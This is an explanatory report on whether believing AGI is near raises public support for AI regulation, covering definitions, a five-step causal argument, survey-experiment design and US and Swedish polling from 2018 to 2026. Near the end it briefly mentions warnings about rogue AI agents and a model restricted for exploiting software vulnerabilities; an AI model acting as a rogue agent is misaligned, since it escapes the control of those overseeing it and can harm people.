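# Does believing that AGI is near raise public support for AI regulation?

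## The claim that nearness raises support, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years. Many people who worry about this want governments to set safety rules first, and they often assume that the public will support such rules once it learns how soon AGI may arrive.

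The assumption shapes how campaigners talk. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until it can go ahead safely and under democratic control. In *core messaging and talking points*, a guide for its spokespeople, PauseAI tells them to point out that AI developers expect to succeed within a few years, and then to add, "If they're even half right, we need to act now."

Some people inside AI companies reason similarly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 to try to "jolt people awake". He wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be as little as one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer. His colleague Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, urged an audience of AI insiders to tell far more people about their own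 worries, and then to listen to the responses. Clark argued that a public debate leaves room for far more drastic policy than a debate among elites.

Other advocates doubt that dates persuade anyone. In the online discussion *Enough about AI timelines*, one supporter of public campaigning argues that forecasts of AGI's arrival cause panic and lead people to quibble over the dates instead of facing the evidence behind them.

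### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the proposed ones differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. In 1997 Gubrud wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a financial test, which is met only when OpenAI develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test AI systems against it in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory.

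Researchers who survey experts often prefer the term "high-level machine intelligence", but it is also ambiguous. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give two meanings for it: a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a machine that outperforms humans at every task. A person could reasonably expect the first by 2030 and the second not for decades, so a date from a survey means little without the wording of the question.

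Transformative AI is AI that changes society or the economy on a very large scale. The usual standard is a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky described in 2016. This definition concerns AI's effects on the world, whereas most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. The two can arrive years apart. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, both of whom could be right.

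Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one way it might come about, in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself.

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone, often one narrower than AGI. For example, Teige reports in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that on November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group, forecast that automated AI researchers would surpass leading unaided human research teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

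Perceived imminence is how soon a person expects AGI to arrive. People can read a message that says "2030" and still believe AGI will never arrive, so researchers have to ask them what they expect rather than infer it from the message. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on a repeated survey that asked US adults to guess how many years from now each of several kinds of AI will exist.

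### Five premises

Spelled out, the claim that nearness raises support has five parts:

1. A message that AGI is near makes people expect it sooner.
2. Expecting it sooner makes it feel close.
3. Feeling that it is close makes people more concerned.
4. Concern makes them more willing to support rules.
5. Support for rules turns into political priority and action.

Each can be true while the next is false.

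A message that AGI is near may not make people expect it sooner. The most obvious reason is that they may not believe it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* warns volunteers that most people first meet the idea of AI wiping out humanity with ridicule and denial, partly because every earlier prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. A forecast that AGI is three years away may get the same reaction. Also, someone who already expects AGI next year will expect it later if they trust a message that says 2030.

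The claim that AGI is near can also fail through a hype backlash, in which listeners take it for marketing or exaggeration and lose trust in the people making it or in the policies they propose. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) tends to ignore statements with so much "future-facing hype", especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy at the same time. (Willison makes a partial exception for Clark, whose newsletter has earned some credit.) This is a problem for campaigners because they often cite these same companies as authorities on how near AGI is.

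Even if the listener accepts the date, AGI still has to feel close, and the date alone may not make it feel that way. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far away something seems in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. A person can agree that AGI will probably arrive in 2030 and still think of it as something that will happen to programmers in California. Campaigners' hopes at this step depend on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely.

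Closeness must then raise concern, meaning how worried people say they are or how large they judge the risks to be. It may not, because people who expect AGI to cure diseases may be pleased to hear that it is coming sooner. Some researchers therefore word their questions to allow for both reactions. In the survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk".

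Whether concern leads to support for a policy also depends on whether people believe the policy would work, which researchers call response efficacy. Without that belief, worry can lead to fatalism, the sense that the outcome will come whatever anyone does. Nearness might even encourage this, since a person who hears that AGI is two years away may reasonably wonder what a legislature could do in that time. PauseAI recognizes this danger and compares the feeling to receiving a cancer diagnosis.

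Distrust matters again at this step, because a listener may worry about AI but still suspect that rules promoted by AI companies, or by people close to them, mainly serve those companies. According to Amodei, sensational warnings and calls for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable and helped turn AI risk into a partisan issue.

Finally, support has to affect what legislators do. Policy support is only agreement, when asked, with a rule or government measure. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. A voter can favor strict AI rules without considering them when voting, and if enough voters are like that, legislators can ignore their views. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* relies on this step, arguing that visible, organized groups of supporters change what is politically feasible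 for policymakers, even those who already agree on the merits.

Not every advocate needs all five premises. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, most people already want AI to slow down, and the obstacles include "lack of urgency", because people underestimate the pace of progress. On that view, news that AGI is near only has to make existing supporters care more and do more. An experiment in which believing AGI is near fails to raise agreement with AI rules would therefore be strong evidence against the ordinary version of the claim, but little evidence against PauseAI's version.

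### Why a poll cannot settle it

The simplest test would be to ask people when they expect AGI and whether they want AI regulated, and check whether the answers correlate. Researchers often run similar tests on related beliefs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to examine how perceived risk and trust relate to support for slowing AI down or banning some forms of it. Such work describes which opinions occur together, but it cannot show that changing one would change another.

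One reason is that the causation may run the other way. Frightened people may read more about AI and pick up short timelines, or may judge AGI to be near because it frightens them. Another is that a third trait may affect both timelines and support for regulation. Suppose technology enthusiasts follow AI closely, expect AGI soon and dislike regulation. A poll would then find short timelines alongside low support for rules, even if hearing a nearer date raised every respondent's support. Analysts can adjust for enthusiasm or any other such trait only if they measured it.

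A survey experiment avoids this problem by creating the difference in belief. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one of several texts to read, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them much alike in politics, age, enthusiasm and everything else. The texts are therefore the cause if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce.

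One group, the control group, reads no text or an unrelated one. Comparing this group with people who read that AGI is near tests whether any news about AGI changes opinion. To isolate the effect of nearness, researchers have to compare a near date with a far one. Menon and Zhang did this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an experiment with a control group and three texts that dated job losses from transformative AI to 2026, 2030 or 2060.

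A careful experiment also includes a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the text changed the belief or feeling it was meant to change. The natural question here is "When do you expect AGI?" If people who read the near date give the same answers as the control group, the text did not change how near they think AGI is. Finding no effect on policy support would then not be evidence about whether perceived imminence matters.

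Random assignment determines which text respondents read, but not how worried each of them becomes. If the respondents who became more worried also became more supportive of regulation, that is still a correlation, with all the problems of a poll. To test whether concern itself raises support, researchers need an experiment that changes concern directly.

### The size of an effect

Researchers report effects in two units. Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions. If 60% of the control group and 64% of the message group favor a rule, the effect is four percentage points. For scales, such as agreement from 1 to 7, researchers often use standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 scale points and the message raises the average by 0.3 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. Either unit can be converted to the other.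 On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation equals 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is five percentage points.

A message can seem to have little effect because almost everyone already supports the rule it argues for. This is called a ceiling effect. For example, a message that wins over one in ten of the people who do not yet support a rule raises support by five percentage points if support starts at 50%, but by only one point if it starts at 90%.

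The chain itself is a more serious reason to expect small effects. The following example is invented. A message shifts the date at which people expect AGI by 0.3 standard deviations. Each full standard deviation of that shift raises concern by 0.3 standard deviations, and each full standard deviation of concern raises policy support by 0.3. None of these links is feeble by the standards of a short text in a survey. But the message delivers only 0.3 of a standard deviation to begin with, so concern rises by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and support rises by

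0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 standard deviations.

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is a little over one percentage point on an evenly split question. An experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups has a four in five chance, the usual standard, of detecting an effect of about 0.125 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.027 with the same probability would take roughly 21,500 people in each group. The example also leaves out the feeling of closeness, and adding it as a fourth link of equal strength would reduce the effect to about 0.008.

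The arithmetic assumes that the message affects support only through the chain and that the links are equally strong in everyone. Either assumption may fail. A text about AGI's arrival may also mention that experts want regulation, which could raise support regardless of when readers expect AGI. Or concern may push half of the respondents toward rules and the other half toward fatalism, so that average support could stay the same even though many individuals changed their views. Researchers who measure only policy support at the end cannot distinguish that outcome from one in which nobody believed the message.

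## When the public expects AGI, and whether that predicts its views on policy

Telling people that AGI is near can only make them expect it sooner if they now expect it later or never. In the United States, there may be fewer such people than campaigners think, because American survey respondents usually give earlier dates than AI researchers do. But in Sweden, most respondents to a 2024 survey thought AGI would never arrive. The questions differed between the surveys, so this gap may not reflect a real difference between the two countries.

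### What people answer

The shortest timelines come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run since 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results of a one-time supplement from May to July 2023. In it, 1,099 US adults guessed "how many years from now" the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be created, and then did the same for "human-level AI" and "artificial superintelligence". The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, so half of the people who gave a number expected AGI by about the middle of 2025. In December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus were predicting AGI in August 2032.

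These seem to be the latest AIMS figures on AGI. In the next wave, in late 2024, the researchers asked a different question, which was when AI would become sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no AGI dates from either.

A more recent poll also found short timelines, this time with definitions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The pollsters defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or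 Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. (The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology.)

Other polls have found that people expect AGI later. In one round of a repeated poll by the research firm Public First, 55% of Americans thought AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier. More recently, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of US adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that some people now expect AGI sooner than they used to, but it doesn't show when they expect it.

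Some Americans also gave short timelines before ChatGPT. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe pooled the individual forecasts, they got a 50% chance by 2026. The same method had given a 50% chance by 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016, but those researchers were asked about a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks.

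The Swedish results look very different. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI development would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and the rest thought it would not.

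The study's abstract puts the expected arrival of AGI more than 20 years away, but the detailed results do not support this. Only a minority of the Swedish respondents expected AGI at all, and about a fifth of that minority (5.4% of all respondents) chose "more than 20 years". Among those who expected AGI, the most common choice was 6 to 10 years, and the median fell in the 11-to-15-year range.

### Why the answers differ so much

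Part of the explanation is that respondents were estimating dates for different events. "All types of jobs" includes nursing, plumbing and hairdressing, so a Swede could expect AI to match humans at all office work and still answer no. Expert forecasts can also change greatly with the wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which is closer to the Swedish wording, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

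The AIMS researchers, by contrast, deliberately left AGI undefined to learn what people understood by it. The answers suggest that many people did not understand it as experts do. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, three years before human-level AI, although most experts would count human-level ability as part of AGI. Some respondents may have taken "general" to mean something like a chatbot that can talk about any subject, which would make two years a cautious guess.

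How researchers treat people who answer "never" matters just as much. Pauketat and colleagues left them out when calculating their medians. The median answer in the Swedish data is 11 to 15 years if these people are left out, but "never" if they are included.

The question format also affects how many people choose "never". The Swedish researchers began with a yes-or-no question, so disbelief was one of only two answers. The 2025 US poll listed "never" as one of eight options, below six that accepted that the technology existed or would exist, and very few people chose it. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had to express disbelief as a low probability. Someone with no opinion might well have entered 50%, which counts as a short timeline on the 10-year question.

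When pollsters let people admit that they do not know, many do. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI surveys and forecasts, lists a 2018 poll of 2,021 people by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It asked how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. A quarter were not sure, 19% thought it very likely and 33% somewhat likely. That is a much more hesitant public than the one in Zhang and Dafoe's survey of the same year, where half of the respondents gave at least a 70% chance within 20 years. ("Take over" may also have put some people off.)

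Some people think AGI already exists. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether AI was better or worse at thinking than each of 14 options, which were mostly well-known figures but also included the respondents themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only option for whom more people chose "worse" than "better". People who believe that AI already thinks as well as they do may answer zero or one when asked how many years away AGI is, which would pull the median down.

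The source of the sample also matters, though probably less. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the late-2024 AIMS survey from 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. The groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 17% of the representative sample believed that sentient AI already existed, versus 11% of the Prolific sample. Demographic differences explained little of the gap in most attitudes, so reweighting a Prolific sample by age or education would not reliably fix it.

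Many of these opinions probably did not exist until a researcher asked for them. In Sweden, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, more than the 28.4% who expected machines that could do every job. People seem more likely to have reacted to each scenario separately than to have answered from a worked-out forecast. Still, someone could consistently expect the first scenario and not the second, because a machine might outwit everyone and be unable to do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair.

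This makes it hard to say whether the public needs to hear that AGI is near. Campaigners in the United States can expect much of their audience to agree already, at least when a pollster lists the options. But a date someone makes up on the spot for a pollster may not affect their other views. A message could still have an effect by leading people to take their casual guesses seriously.

The 2025 poll offers limited evidence of how people respond to such messages. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI which said that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Yet according to Bryson Gillette, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Because everyone read the same description, the poll cannot show whether it shortened anyone's timeline, but it clearly did not persuade most people.

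### Whether people with short timelines want more rules

The Sentience Institute argued from the AIMS medians that if people expect AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect greater public support for AI legislation in the near future. It reasoned that expectations signal what people care about. It added that policymakers may also expect these systems soon and therefore give AI a higher priority.

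The survey shows that the US public as a whole expected AGI soon and that most Americans favored strict rules, including a ban on AGI smarter than humans. It does not establish that the two views are linked. People who expected AGI in two years may have been no keener on a ban than those who expected it in thirty.

The institute predicted that support would grow, but a belief can explain that growth only if the belief has changed. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey already thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not within ten years, well before AI legislation was a prominent issue. People may now hold that belief more firmly or feel it more strongly, but the median dates don't measure this.

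The obvious test is to compare the policy views of people with short and long timelines within one survey. No one appears to have published such a comparison, although several research teams had the data for one. Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 people both when they expected AGI and what they thought of slowdowns and bans, but the correlations they published in 2023 were between broader attitudes, such as perceived threat and trust in AI. Bryson Gillette broke down support for regulation by party, age, income, AI knowledge and AI use, but not by expected AGI date. Zhang and Dafoe examined which groups supported developing high-level machine intelligence, but did not relate that support to people's forecasts.

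The closest substitute is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which draws on the AIMS supplement. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI down and bans. With trust, demographics and exposure to AI held constant, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowdowns and from 20% to 46% for bans.

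This is decent correlational evidence for the fourth premise, that concern and policy support go together. It does not support the earlier premises, because respondents' own timelines were not among the predictors. A person can think that AI is very dangerous but AGI is distant, or that AGI is near but AI is not very dangerous. The AIMS data are public, so any researcher could add the timeline answers to the model.

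### What could create or hide a link

Even that analysis would have to deal with third traits that are related to both timelines and policy views.

Knowledge of AI is a good candidate. The 2025 pollsters scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 86% thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 71% wanted it either never developed or held back until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Among low scorers the figures were 59% and 45%. Suppose that within the high-, moderate- and low-scoring groups, the two opinions had nothing to do with each other. In the whole sample, about 60% of those who expected expert-level AI would still want it stopped or held back, against 57% of everyone else. Knowledge alone would have created a gap of more than three percentage points. (These figures concern whether people expect the technology, not when, so they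 are only a rough guide to timelines.)

People who use AI a lot, or who consider themselves experts, tend to be less supportive of regulation. Among those who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users. In the AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI and to stories about it were slightly less likely to support a slowdown, although this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for trust. If heavy users also expect AGI soonest, their views could hide a link between short timelines and support for regulation.

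But it is not clear that people who know more about AI expect AGI sooner. In the 2025 poll, self-described experts were slightly less likely than the public as a whole to think expert-level AI would be developed, 71% against 75%. Among Swedes who expected AGI, self-rated knowledge was unrelated to the date they chose, and those who rated their knowledge higher tended to choose later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents with computer science or engineering degrees also had slightly longer timelines than the rest. Some enthusiasts do expect AGI next year and hate regulation, but there may be too few of them to affect a national poll much.

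Gender probably does little to create or hide a link between expectations about AGI and policy views, because it is barely related to those expectations. Women in the AIMS supplement supported slowdowns and bans more than men did. But gender was unrelated to timelines in Sweden, and in the 2025 US poll 74% of women and 76% of men expected expert-level AI to be developed.

Optimism about AGI could also hide a link between expecting it soon and supporting regulation, and this possibility is harder to rule out. In the 2018 survey, people who expected better effects from high-level machine intelligence tended to support developing it more (a correlation of 0.69). Their optimism could hide the link if they also expect AGI sooner.

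The Swedish data suggest that both optimists and pessimists expect AGI soon. Among people who expected both developments, the expected date for AGI had a correlation of 0.57 with the date for a major improvement in living standards, and of 0.41 with the date for a major rise in unemployment. People who expected AGI sooner thus tended to expect each of these changes sooner too, so a person's timeline is little guide to whether they fear AGI. Among those who fear it, a nearer date might go with stronger support for regulation, but an analysis would have to separate them from people who look forward to it.

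## How much support AI rules have in polls, and whether it rose as AI advanced

Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI, whenever they expect AGI to arrive. Quinnipiac University released a national poll of adults on September 30, 2026, in which 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 74% thought it "very important" for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and another 17% thought it somewhat important.

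Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for how American AI companies should handle the pace of development. The most popular was to slow down (47%), followed by stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported a similar preference for slowing AI development rather than stopping it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a third poll from the same month, which asked about the pace of AI without proposing a remedy. AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with a research organization, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and roughly a quarter said the pace was about right. About eight in ten thought the government should make it a high priority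 to keep AI under human control.

Support is also high for rules that have little to do with AGI. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that about 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children. (Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI.) General support for "AI rules" is therefore weak evidence of how many people have AGI in mind.

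### Polls from groups that want regulation

Some of the most detailed polls on advanced AI come from organizations with a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants binding rules and accused AI companies of hampering "meaningful guardrails". It called the results of its October 2025 survey of 2,000 adults "a clear mandate for policymakers". In that survey, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. On superhuman AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should.

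*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute describes its research as independent, but its polls also serve a lobbying campaign. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation, refers to the results as "our polling" and calls for new laws "now".

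These interests do not seem to have inflated overall support. Quinnipiac has no obvious stake, and its 86% is higher than any figure the AI Policy Institute found for federal oversight. Gallup got a similar result in 2025 with a partner whose main concern is American technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In a Fox News poll of registered voters (Balara, 2025), eight in ten favored careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

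The AI Policy Institute's sample is a stronger reason to doubt its results than its motives are. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, whereas AP-NORC and the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, recruit their panels by random selection. The institute found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. Pew, polling in the same month, found no such gap between the youngest and oldest adults. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to make the institute's 32-point gap look reliable.

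### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models and highest when respondents chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation.

Some of this 19-point range reflects real differences between policies, since a person can want safety standards without wanting national-security testing. But the wording of the alternatives clearly mattered too. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option, which only 8% chose, put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. When the institute instead asked people to choose between a formal review, like the one for new drugs, and a "light touch", 68% supported oversight and 20% chose the light touch.

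In a cleaner test, the institute asked about local bans on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. It worded the ban identically in two questions but changed the alternative. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when it was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

Wording matters even more for a pause in AI development. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. When asked whether companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% of the same voters agreed. That statement covers fewer systems than the ban. It also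 didn't require voters to choose between policies, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

The same difference probably explains why the Future of Life Institute found far more support for a pause than Quinnipiac did. In the institute's survey, 64% of Americans wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Since 73% of the same respondents favored slow, heavily regulated development, many must have endorsed both. Quinnipiac made people choose one option, and fewer than a third chose a pause, while more chose slowing down.

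Offering a "not sure" option can make polls harder to compare. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers about pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the "too fast" share was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The two polls don't show whether this share was lower in AP-NORC's poll because some people had become less worried about the pace or because unsure people tend to say "about right" when they have to choose.

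### What changed between 2023 and 2026

AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and warnings about it grew louder. If awareness of rapid progress raises support for rules, support should have grown over this period. This is only a rough test, and it requires questions that pollsters repeated in the same words, because a change in wording can look like a change in opinion. For example, the Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Fear may have grown, but Quinnipiac also asked about a much weaker possibility.

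Several pollsters have repeated a question exactly, including Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), Napolitan News Service (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 38% (Dec. 2022), 52% (Aug. 2023), 51% (Aug. 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
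| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Napolitan News Service | AI programs like ChatGPT are bad for America | 34% (June 2023), 28% (July 2025), 39% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (Sept. 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
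| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb.–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |

The best evidence for the campaigners' view is the 14-point rise in concern about AI in Pew's polls between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew ran the first poll about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next few months, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and leading researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction.

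After that, concern stopped rising but AI kept improving. In both August 2023 and June 2026, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The AI Policy Institute cites independent measurements in which the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, that length would have grown about 32-fold between the two polls.

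The average stayed flat, but concern changed considerably within age groups. According to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why their views moved in opposite directions.

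In both the Gallup and Napolitan polls, opinion of AI improved between 2023 and 2025 and then worsened, so negative views did not rise steadily there either. The share who said AI does "more harm than good" was almost the same in Gallup's 2026 poll as in 2023, but the share who said AI is "bad for America" in Napolitan's polls ended five points higher.

Quinnipiac's polls cover a shorter period. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, then hardly changed by September, despite major AI news in those six months. In April, according to the AI Policy Institute, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because it could find and exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software. By the autumn, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), leaders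 of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the question was about day-to-day life, so someone newly afraid of superintelligence could still expect AI to help with their work and give the same answer as before.

The questions about policy are more relevant, but pollsters have repeated them over shorter periods. The five-point rise in Quinnipiac's figure for "not doing enough" is only slightly more than sampling error could produce. Annenberg's poll measures change more precisely because it interviewed the same 1,241 people both times. The share of them who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). Support for regulation may therefore have grown a little in those four months, but it almost certainly did not surge.

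There is less evidence from before 2025. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that favors AI regulation, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll on the same list, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, a combined 77% chose slowing or stopping. The wording and the groups surveyed differed, so the differences between these figures are weak evidence that opinion changed. But a large majority clearly wanted slower development by mid-2023.

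Majorities also favored stricter AI rules when polls mentioned possible drawbacks. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. A year earlier, the same firm had found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

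Fear for jobs rose more consistently than support for regulation did. In Pew's polls, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's polls, which asked about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, which set no time limit, it rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

### Why these trends cannot isolate nearness

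None of these trends includes a check on whether AI progress changed when people expect AGI. Pollsters rarely repeat questions about timelines, and in the Public First poll described earlier, expectations of human-level AI barely changed in a year. Support for rules may have stayed fairly flat because AI improved without changing when people expect AGI.

A rise in support would be just as hard to interpret, because much else changed too. For example, the share of employed people who feared that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% between Quinnipiac University's 2025 and 2026 polls. Someone with that fear might want regulation without having any view about AGI.

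Data centers also became a prominent political issue. In the four months between Annenberg's two polls, opposition to building them locally rose from 49% to 61%. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Anger about electricity bills can turn people against AI companies, and perhaps toward regulating them, whether or not AGI is near.

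News about incidents also makes the polls harder to interpret. Quinnipiac published its September poll after warnings about rogue AI agents. A report that an AI system has misbehaved may make people expect AGI sooner, but it also gives them a direct reason to want rules. Even polls taken the day before and the day after such a report could not separate these two effects.

Party politics affects answers to some questions more than others. Asking whether the government has done too little to regulate AI is partly asking about the president, and Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down. In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in the same month to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, the gap was only five points, 82% to 77%. A change of president could shift the answers to Annenberg's question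 even if nobody changed their mind about what the rules should be. Gottfried and colleagues found a shift that fits this explanation. Between 2024 and early 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%, and Democrats became more skeptical than Republicans.

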